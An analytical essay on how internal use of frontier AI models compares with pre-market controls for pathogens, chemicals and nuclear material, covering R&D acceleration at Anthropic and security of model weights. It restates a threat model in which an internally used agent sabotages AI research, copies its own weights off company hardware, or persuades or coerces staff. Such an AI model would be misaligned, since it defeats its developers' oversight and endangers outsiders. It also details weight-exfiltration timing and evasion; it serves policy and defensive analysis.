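# How internal use of frontier AI differs from hazardous research before market release

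## What is internal AI use, and which older controls is it compared with?

Internal AI use is the use of an AI model by the organisation that developed it, whether or not anyone outside ever gets access. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers' own staff typically use a new frontier model for weeks or months before customers get access, and some models never go on general sale. Staff use these models to write software, produce training data and run experiments, and some of this work contributes to the next model.

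Many AI company safety policies focus on public release. In several older industries, government control starts much earlier. An American laboratory needs a federal certificate before it may keep Ebola virus, and a company needs a licence to run a nuclear research reactor. Advocates of rules for internal AI use often cite such laws as precedents. Whether these precedents apply depends on what makes those laws work and whether the same conditions exist for AI.

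A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers, and afterwards anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Developers save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and staff can start working with an early checkpoint while training continues. An agent is a model set up to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as code, files and the internet, sometimes with nobody checking each step.

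Some of a model's safeguards are trained into its weights, and the rest are in the software around them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it automatically rerouted certain risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, so the rerouting is a layer that a developer can add or leave out.

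*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), defines "internal deployment" as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Under this definition, a model no longer counts once it is released. A broader definition that includes internal use after release is more useful for comparing controls, because a company's engineers can keep using a model for the same work after customers get it.

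### Fewer safeguards, wider permissions, earlier access

Outsiders know little about how companies use their own models, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of internal and released systems is partly speculative. They reason that a developer can use a model internally at any stage of safety development, including before adding safeguards. Researchers also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, so companies do not release them to the public. Safeguards often reduce a model's capability somewhat, which creates pressure to weaken them for internal work. A company also has less reason to polish a system that only employees use, because its reputation with customers is not at stake.

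Permissions may differ even more. A model that helps train its successor needs a lot of computing power and probably access to the company's code, which it may be able to change without human review. As an extreme case, Stix and colleagues imagine a model with permission to alter its own weights, its training or the systems that oversee it. They had no public evidence of what permissions any company actually grants. They had a little evidence on timing, as OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

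Anthropic has since published much more about one case, Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. In April 2026 the company withheld it from general sale and offered it to selected partners for defensive work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that the model was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. The dates in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model agree. Staff got the first early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour, and the card came out 42 days later, on 7 April. It was the first time Anthropic had held such a review before widespread internal use. A helpful-only version with no safeguards also existed during training.

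Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a model that was widely deployed across research, model training and security, and used extensively as an autonomous agent, though it had no permission to manage access controls. Staff often gave it more powerful tools than its predecessors had, and interacted with it less while it worked. This compares generations of models, so it does not establish that employees' versions had wider permissions than partners' versions, as the theory holds. Employees' early access is much better documented than their wider permissions.

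Anthropic also concedes that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it began using them internally. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behaviour emerged only in monitored use after the 24-hour review.

### Why testing before release comes too late

More than a year earlier, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) had explained why this period should concern people outside the company. The piece, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, starts with products for which a check before release works well. Carmakers run crash tests, toymakers look for choking hazards, and makers of medical devices run clinical trials. These products mainly put customers at risk, and there are no customers until the product goes on sale.

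A powerful AI model can harm people who never buy or use it, and METR describes three ways this could happen before release. A thief could steal the weights. An employee could misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. The model, working as an agent, could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging further AI research, copying its weights off the company's hardware, or persuading or coercing people to help it. A test held after months of internal use comes too late to prevent harm by the employee or the agent during those months. Testing does little to prevent theft, whenever it is done, because it doesn't secure the weights.

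According to a footnote, the risks of using a model internally end when the company stops using it, but training is much harder to reverse, because once the weights exist someone can steal them, even if nobody trains the model further. Controls therefore need to start before public release. Security has to be in place by the time there are weights worth stealing, and testing and monitoring by the time staff begin to rely on the model. METR recommends that developers forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, secure existing weights before they build anything more powerful, and test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wants them to publish their policies and protect whistleblowers. METR still considers testing before release necessary to guard against misuse by outside customers.

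When METR published its essay, the argument was about what could happen. The essay cites no theft of a frontier model and no agent that had sabotaged research. Its argument about timing doesn't need such a case, because a check at release is late if any of the three dangers is real. Nor does accepting that argument require believing the danger is large. Even after the surprises of Mythos Preview's early internal use, Anthropic rated the overall risk of serious harm from the model acting against its developer's intentions as very low, though higher than for its earlier models.

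### What other industries require before sale

METR notes in one sentence that society already demands strong security from pathogen researchers and nuclear developers long before anyone deploys their work. Stix and colleagues examined the actual rules in US law. They gave the most space to pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides because accidents in those areas most resemble the AI accidents they fear, which would be severe, far-reaching, fast and hard to undo.

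Pathogens face the strictest control of the three. Anyone who wants to possess or use an agent or toxin on the federal list, which includes Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, needs a certificate of registration from the Department of Health and Human Services. Applicants must submit a biosafety plan, an incident response plan, and a security plan that covers physical security, inventory and information systems. The Attorney General also conducts a security risk assessment of them. These requirements apply whatever the purpose of the work, so a university that will never sell anything must also register.

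For new chemicals, controls on research are much lighter. A manufacturer that makes small quantities solely for research does not have to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or get an official's approval. Before it exposes employees or anyone else, however, it must use the information it holds to assess the health risks and tell everyone who may come into contact with the substance about any risks. Test marketing, the distribution of a limited amount to a limited number of potential customers, does require the agency's permission. The manufacturer has to show that the trial poses no unreasonable risk and state in its application the maximum quantity, the maximum number of people who will receive the chemical or be exposed to it, and how long the trial will last.

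A company that wants to test an unregistered pesticide applies to the EPA for an experimental use permit and submits the results of any appropriate earlier tests on the target organism, other nearby plants and animals, and the environment. Stix and colleagues interpret the rules as allowing the agency to block the trial if the safety data are insufficient.

The remaining cases need only a line each.

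- A test reactor needs a construction permit and then an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with a safety analysis at each stage.
- An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which confines it to a designated area away from dense population.
- Trial drugs and medical devices are on the list of industries that Stix and colleagues examined, but they do not describe the rules; the familiar control is the clinical trial, in which volunteers agree to take part.

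In each of the permit systems, the applicant first makes a case for safety, and the permit then restricts what the applicant may do. Stix and colleagues base proposals for AI companies on these systems. They adapt caps on the number of people in a test-marketing trial into internal rules about which staff may use a model and for what, and the incident plans of pathogen laboratories into emergency plans drawn up with governments. A government agency grants the permits for pesticides and reactors, but under the proposals a board set up by the AI company, preferably of outside experts, would decide on internal use. Government officials might take over that role if models become relevant to national security.

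Stix and colleagues moved aircraft and reactors to an appendix because accidents there are usually more local. That is a sensible way to decide which industries are dangerous in the same way as AI, but it doesn't establish whether an industry's controls would work inside an AI company, which depends on how each control operates.

### Five conditions behind the controls

The details of these rules point to five facts about the world that the controls need, here called working conditions.

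First, most of the older controls depend on whether somebody is studying the thing or using it for gain. New chemicals are regulated lightly only while the work on them is research, and an aircraft's experimental certificate is valid only for the purpose the agency issued it for. A reactor facility that does both research and commercial work needs the commercial class of licence once more than half of its annual cost goes to commercial purposes other than research. Pathogen registration is the exception, because it applies whatever the purpose.

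The second condition is that someone can count or measure the hazardous material or activity. Pathogen laboratories keep inventories, chemical manufacturers declare a maximum quantity, and the operator of an experimental aircraft estimates the number of flights or the time the experiment will take. An inspector can use these figures to notice that a vial is missing or that a trial has exceeded its permit.

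Third, someone has named the hazard in advance. This is clearest for pathogens, where work requires registration only if it involves a listed organism. It is less clear for chemicals and pesticides, because nobody can have listed a new substance. But the kinds of harm are familiar, so applicants know to look for toxicity in people, damage to plants and effects on wildlife.

The fourth is a physical boundary. A pathogen is kept in a secured room, and a reactor is on a site that guards can patrol. The pesticide rules refer to effects "at or near the site of application", and the aircraft rules refer to an area on a map. All of these controls rely on the assumption that an official at the boundary could tell what is inside.

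Finally, the people exposed can be identified. A chemical manufacturer can warn everyone who may come into contact with a substance only if it can work out who they are. Aviation rules have a similar effect because a test flight that stays away from densely populated areas puts few strangers at risk, even though nobody knows their names.

The industries depend on these conditions to different degrees, so it is easier to compare AI with them one control at a time than to decide whether AI "is like" a virus or a reactor. For each control, one can identify the condition it depends on and check whether that condition holds for a model in internal use. The control can transfer if the condition holds or if something else can do the same job. Otherwise, people end up filling in a form without making anyone safer.

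### What an imperfect analogy can teach

Scholars have already debated what AI governance can learn from nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw such lessons, found by searching academic databases and the web. It groups them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Only the studies of domestic safety regulation come close to addressing internal use. This group is relatively new, and Hatz finds it quite optimistic. It draws on nuclear regulation for incident reporting, liability rules, and the principle that a developer must demonstrate that risks stay below a preset limit.

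The works she reviews agree that AI and nuclear technology both have peaceful and dangerous uses and could do harm on a very large scale. They also repeatedly note that AI is software, which is harder to monitor than nuclear material; that private companies lead its development, whereas states led the development of the bomb; that it changes very fast; and that there is no consensus about its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. For reasons like these, most of the studies that discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, stress the limits of the model.

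Hatz argues, against critics who find the nuclear analogy of little use, that most of its uses do not require the two fields to match. Nuclear history offers concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe precisely how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. It also makes bold proposals respectable, since statesmen once seriously discussed placing atomic energy under international control. Finally, it offers warnings, which can come directly from the differences between the fields. For example, people can learn about AI by discovering that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for it, and why.

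She argues persuasively that people working on AI can learn from nuclear cases, but she deliberately claims less about policy. She says that transferring a nuclear rule directly would require a much closer similarity than the other uses of the comparison do. Her sample also somewhat favours her conclusion, because it included only studies that engaged properly with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI. That would have excluded most sceptics who thought the comparison not worth pursuing. The idea of treating a difference as a finding still holds despite this bias. If a condition that made an older control work does not hold for internal AI use, that difference shows which part of the control needs a substitute.

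Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which, unlike model weights, cannot be downloaded. In a work included in Hatz's review, Sastry and colleagues propose tracking advanced computer chips for AI. Chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so officials could in principle count them. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear control has no equivalent to the release of trained weights. Counting chips can therefore help officials judge who is able to train a frontier model, but not how many copies of a finished model exist.

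## What changes when the thing being tested is also used for work?

The US exemption for new chemicals made in small quantities for research makes an unusually clear distinction between research and use. EPA's *Exemption for research and development* (2024), section 720.36 of the federal environmental code, requires the manufacturer to make the substance "solely" for research and development, and requires a technically qualified person to use it or directly supervise its use. A company loses the exemption if it puts any amount to another commercial use, unless the substance is present only as an impurity or as part of a manufactured article.

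The rule is even less strict for work that stays in a laboratory. The EPA defines a laboratory as a contained facility that handles relatively small quantities "on a non-production basis", in vessels that one person can easily manipulate. If staff there follow prudent practices for substances of unknown toxicity, the manufacturer doesn't have to review what it knows about the health risks. This leniency makes sense because a few grams in a flask can hurt only a few people, and a company that earns nothing from them has little reason to make more.

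### Research on a thing and work done with it

The research exemption in the Toxic Substances Control Act covers both research on a substance and the use of that substance to research something else. The passage quoted in EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* refers to research on "such substance, or another substance", including research to develop a product. A new solvent that a company uses only to work out how to make a better drug ingredient would therefore stay exempt, but it would lose the exemption if the company also used it to clean its production line.

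A frontier model in internal use falls on both sides of this line. Evaluators who test whether it can find software flaws are doing research on the model, while engineers who have it write code for an experiment on the next model are doing research with it. When it fixes the billing system or helps defend the company's network, it is doing ordinary commercial work. Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview widely in research, model training and security, so the same weights were being studied, used for research and relied on as infrastructure.

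If AI law copied the chemical exemption, a model would lose the exemption by doing commercial work, such as repairing the billing system. But a model that did nothing except help build its successor could stay exempt, because that is research on "another" model for the development of a product. Helping to build a successor is one of the uses that most worries people who want rules for internal AI. The chemical exemption can be broad because the quantities are small and because any new substance that comes out of the research is itself subject to the rule. A model has no quantity in this sense, and a rule would apply to its successor only after the model had helped build it.

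The rule on leftover chemicals has a similar gap. Once research ends, a company may burn what remains as fuel or turn it into other chemicals for sale. The nearest AI equivalent would be using a retired research model's output to train a commercial model. An AI version of the exemption would work better if it covered only tests of the model itself and limited the tools and data the model could reach during those tests.

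### How research work becomes a better model

The feedback starts when a researcher gives the current model an ordinary task, such as speeding up a piece of training code or testing a new way of filtering data. Agents write the code, run the experiment and report the result. If the change helps, engineers add it to the next training run, which produces a more capable model for the same computing power. The researcher can then give that model longer or harder tasks.

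Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. With a constant, c, to set the scale, it is:

dA/dt = c L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, while at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas.

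Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c L^λ A^(−β). If labour stays constant and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises. Most industries seem to follow this pattern. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that steady progress has required ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

Now suppose AI supplies the labour. If doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips do twice as much research, L is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate then rises whenever λ is greater than β. With illustrative values of λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 23%. If λ is only 0.3, each doubling lowers it by about 7%. The software still improves, but the feedback is too weak to keep raising its growth rate.

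Scarce computing power could push λ down. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with final training runs taking the other 10%. A thousand extra agents can propose a thousand extra experiments, but if the chips are already busy, most of those experiments have to wait and the extra labour adds little. The agents also need chips to run on, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

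Progress can also stall because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. If training has two necessary stages with equal costs and agents can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half, even if that stage becomes free. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also describe a slower loop that could relieve the shortage of chips, in which better models bring in more money and the developer spends it on more computing power.

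### How strong is the feedback so far?

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Both figures measure the volume of code, so they would rise if agents wrote longer programs for the same job, or if engineers stopped typing code that they still had to design. Because code is now written faster, human review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

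Research judgement is harder to measure, but Anthropic staff have compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues, who report this comparison, also write that on benchmarks, models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging.

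Staff surveys are easier to run but less credible. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An influential 2025 study found that AI made software engineers less productive. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Earlier METR research also showed that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

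The best outside evidence about the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

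METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1, which is almost no speed-up, to 2.9.

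METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offers two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would mean some of the apparent acceleration comes from a poor baseline. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. This figure matches the share of code that Claude writes only by coincidence. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

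Employees using the most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A twelvefold gain can be consistent with the company moving only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and the other 45% took as long as before, the work would take about half the time overall. The staff may also be overestimating their gains, for the reasons METR gave in its earlier review.

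The most important fact for rules about internal use is that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026. In the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Officials who looked only at models on sale would have underestimated the change.

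Readers cannot check much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

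Anthropic had been more cautious in public, stating in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

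Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, and people who have seen the evidence disagree about whether the company has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has probably passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic says it has not yet identified any current model as past the threshold and is still evaluating the data.

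### Why a doubled pace need not keep doubling

Progress can become faster without becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only if better AI would keep speeding up progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs did not grow. A new tool could, for example, double a company's pace once without causing any further acceleration.

Their rough calculation puts the feedback below the level at which acceleration sustains itself. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: how much software efficiency grows in response to research effort, how much scores on the Epoch index rise with efficiency, and how much a higher score adds to research effort. They estimate the first at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the second at about 6.5. Each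 extra index point would therefore have to add at least 15% to research productivity.

To estimate the actual gain, they spread the fourfold productivity improvement that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain even smaller.

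The calculation also has weaknesses that could make it underestimate acceleration. It averages the gain over 16 points, which hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising. They also pair a survey from Mythos Preview's documentation with the benchmark score of a different model. By the same arithmetic, the later doubling in self-reported productivity would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if the newest internal model were less than about five points ahead of Mythos 5. Informal polls are too weak to support that conclusion, but they show how easily the result could change.

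METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks significant enough to stop further progress, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. This is consistent with a strengthening loop but doesn't confirm one. The two pieces of work are not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR, and both mainly concern tasks whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think progress on these "narrow" tasks could accelerate well before AI improves at messier work. That would still matter for internal use, because a lot of AI research consists of code and measurable experiments.

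All this evidence comes from one company. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance deep learning and alignment research by March 2028, but that is a target, not a measurement.

### What a restriction costs the developer

When a regulator delays a trial drug, the company loses future income, possibly a lot of it, but its chemists work as fast as before because they don't use the drug as a tool. If an AI developer has to stop using an internal model, it loses the model's work that same day. Engineers go back to an older model, experiments take longer, and the next model arrives later, which also delays any help it would have given in developing its successor.

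METR's central estimates give a rough idea of how much a company might depend on this work. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, losing that extra help would reduce its pace to about 1.2 times the old one, or 40% slower than now. Restricting only the newest model would slow the company less, since staff could still use its predecessor.

Competition makes it harder for a developer to give up a research tool. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has called for a system that would let several developers in several countries slow down together, and argues that a pause by one company alone would only change who leads. That argument suits a company that wants to keep going, but a developer that gives up a research tool does fall behind rivals that keep theirs. A drug company that waits for approval, by contrast, usually has rivals waiting under the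 same rules.

Productive internal use also weakens the main power behind pre-market control, which is the power to withhold approval. A drug company puts up with trials because it can't earn anything from the drug until a regulator allows the sale. A frontier model is valuable as soon as staff can use it, so a developer could benefit from it for months, or indefinitely, without needing permission to sell it. Withholding approval would have little effect on a developer that never meant to release the model.

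Relying on the developer to notice when its models have become too powerful is a problem because the managers who would have to restrict a model also depend on it to meet their deadlines. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that AI could speed up model development faster than the company can develop, test and apply safety measures. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company also admitted it had not always recognised significant acceleration immediately. That admission is more informative than the warning, which is weak evidence about the future because companies list all sorts of unlikely risks in such filings.

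Developers have a selfish reason to pay for testing and monitoring of internal models, even without a law. If a model writes faulty or sabotaged code, the developer's own systems are likely to suffer first, and the damage may carry over to the next model. Developers have much less selfish reason to worry about harm that falls mainly on outsiders, or to give up a useful model because of a danger that might never appear.

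### Chemical plants already face half of this problem

Chemical plants, unlike pathogen research and drug trials, use hazardous materials in productive work every day, so dangerous things are not always kept in research until someone approves them for sale. Shutting a plant costs its owner money immediately. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, issued a rule to prevent catastrophic releases of toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals from such plants, or to limit the damage (OSHA 1992).

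OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* applies to any process that involves a listed chemical above a set quantity, or a large amount of flammable gas or liquid. A "process" includes using, storing, making, handling or moving the chemical on site. With a few exceptions, such as shops and oil drilling, the rule applies whether the company is doing research, making a product for sale or using the chemical for its own purposes.

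An employer first writes down what it knows about the process, including the toxicity of the chemicals, the largest amount it intends to keep, the safe limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, and the consequences of going outside them. A team, which must include someone with experience of the process, then does a hazard analysis. One accepted method is the fault tree, in which analysts start with an accident and work backwards to the failures that could combine to cause it. The team must consider previous incidents, human factors and what would happen if the safeguards failed. A qualified team must update the analysis at least every five years.

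Before hazardous chemicals enter a new plant, the employer must check that the equipment matches the design, that emergency procedures are adequate, that operators have finished their training and that the recommendations from the hazard analysis have been dealt with. A plant needs another safety review after any modification big enough to change the written safety information.

Smaller changes go through a procedure called management of change. Before altering the chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, the employer must consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train workers whose jobs the change affects before the altered process starts. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the same design specification as the old one.

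The employer must also begin investigating a serious accident or near miss within 48 hours and check its own compliance every three years. No official has to approve the hazard analysis, the start-up or the change. Productive work can therefore continue without waiting for permits, but the rules rely heavily on the employer's honesty, and a company could complete all the documents and still run an unsafe plant.

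Most of these duties would make sense inside an AI company. The company could do a hazard analysis before staff begin to rely on a model, and Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a small version of a pre-startup check. Management of change may be the most useful duty. A developer can increase the danger without releasing anything, for instance by letting an agent edit training code, giving it internet access or removing a monitor. Each of these changes would benefit from a written reason, an assessment of the likely effects and a named person who approves it.

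The exception for replacements in kind should be much narrower for AI. Engineers can check a new valve against a specification, but they can't specify everything a model might do, so a new checkpoint should count as a change even if it has the same name, tools and permissions as the last one. Worrying behaviour emerged after Mythos Preview's first review, which is a good reason not to assume that a short check has covered everything.

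Other details need changing too. The list of chemicals and quantities has no obvious AI equivalent. OSHA also defines a catastrophic release by the danger to employees in the workplace, which is too narrow for a model that can act over the internet. According to the text that J. J. Keller (2024) reproduces, a separate environmental programme for chemical accidents also requires a hazard analysis, but accepts one that a company has already done for OSHA. AI regulators could do the same, so that one analysis satisfies agencies with different concerns.

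Speed is a bigger difficulty. A five-year review cycle is far too slow for a company that finished training three models in about four months. Reviewing every edit an agent makes would also be too slow, because human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company could use AI to review changes, but then it would depend on a model to catch its own mistakes or another model's. A more practical rule would require human approval only for changes in what agents are able or allowed to do, and use automated checks and sampling for the rest.

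Companies in other industries also work with dangerous products before selling them, but in an AI company the model helps to develop the next one, and each improvement can make the next arrive sooner. Petrol doesn't help to design the next refinery, so a refinery's hazard stays roughly the same until someone decides to alter the plant. An AI company's hazard review can be out of date soon after it is done, so a new analysis should be due whenever a model gains significant new abilities or permissions.

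## Can a laboratory contain something that can be copied?

Reviewers assessing hazards at a chemical plant can assume that the chemicals stay in their tanks unless someone moves them. But someone can copy model weights out of an AI company while the originals stay in place. Many older controls need something that officials can count, and nuclear material accounting relies on counting the most.

### How nuclear accounts reveal a loss

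A nuclear operator keeps a running account of the plutonium and uranium in each part of a site. At intervals, staff measure what is actually there and compare it with the account. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts include anything the plant produces, and shipments include other recorded reductions, such as measured waste. If a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should then hold 90 kg. If staff find only 82 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kg.

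The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. Inspectors also consider how quickly someone could use stolen material. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb components would take seven to ten days. If the plutonium were still in used reactor fuel, it would take one to three months, so metal needs more frequent checks.

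These accounts can miss a theft. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* explains that MUF should be zero where staff count separate items, but that measurement error makes some difference normal where a plant processes material in bulk. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant. At a plant handling 800 kg a year, that would be 8 kg, so a thief could try to take a whole significant quantity gradually and hide the loss in the error. Critics also think the significant quantities are too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut them to about an eighth of their current size, which would lower the one for plutonium to 1 kg.

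Even so, the method can catch a large theft, because stolen plutonium is no longer in the store.

### Why a count cannot reveal a stolen copy

Suppose an AI company starts the month with four copies of a model's weights, makes two more and deletes one. It should have five, and a count finds five. If a thief then copies the file, the number of copies made and the number that have left both rise by one. The company still has five copies, so material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero both before and after the theft. Counting more often wouldn't reveal the theft, because none of the company's copies is missing.

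Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also point out that routine inspections can detect tiny physical traces of nuclear material and expose secret work. Copying a file leaves no such traces, so the only evidence may be in the company's own computer logs.

A register of copies is still useful for deciding what to guard. The American research organisation RAND (2024) warns that good security around one copy achieves little if a less secure copy exists elsewhere, and recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk about protecting weights, says some researchers still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops.

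The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* asks developers to list every model in internal use, including helpful-only versions and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. Developers may never test some of these models for dangerous capabilities because they don't plan to release them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report groups the company's internal models by family instead of listing each one, so a variant without safeguards could appear under the same name as the public version.

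### What a limit on outgoing data can do

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, a scarce input that a few suppliers can withhold from everyone else. This is a good objection to controlling AI in general, but it is less convincing for one unreleased model, because until the weights leak, they exist only where the developer has put them. The weights are also very large, and RAND notes that most uses don't require anyone to read the whole file.

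A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter needs one byte. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second would send the file in about 2.2 hours. If the company limits outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, the same transfer would take about 9 days.

The slower connection, at 10 megabits a second, can still carry some 200,000 English words a second, assuming about six bytes per word, including the space. A limit on connection speed could therefore seriously hinder a thief while being hardly noticeable to an engineer reading answers.

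Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) make this limit central to their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They would keep the weights in isolated "weight enclaves" and enforce the limit in hardware, so that it would hold even if nobody noticed the attempted theft. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave.

Text easily meets that condition, but some other work doesn't. For example, training one model across several sites can involve moving huge amounts of data between them. Under the draft, anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks, which guards can count and stop at a door. That requirement might make such training impossible.

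The nine-day figure also depends on its assumptions. A thief who compressed each parameter to half a byte, losing some quality, would need half as long. A patient thief could spread the transfer over months to make it less conspicuous, and a second connection without a limit would make the first limit pointless. Some of the security and AI experts whom RAND interviewed thought such a limit would be extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive.

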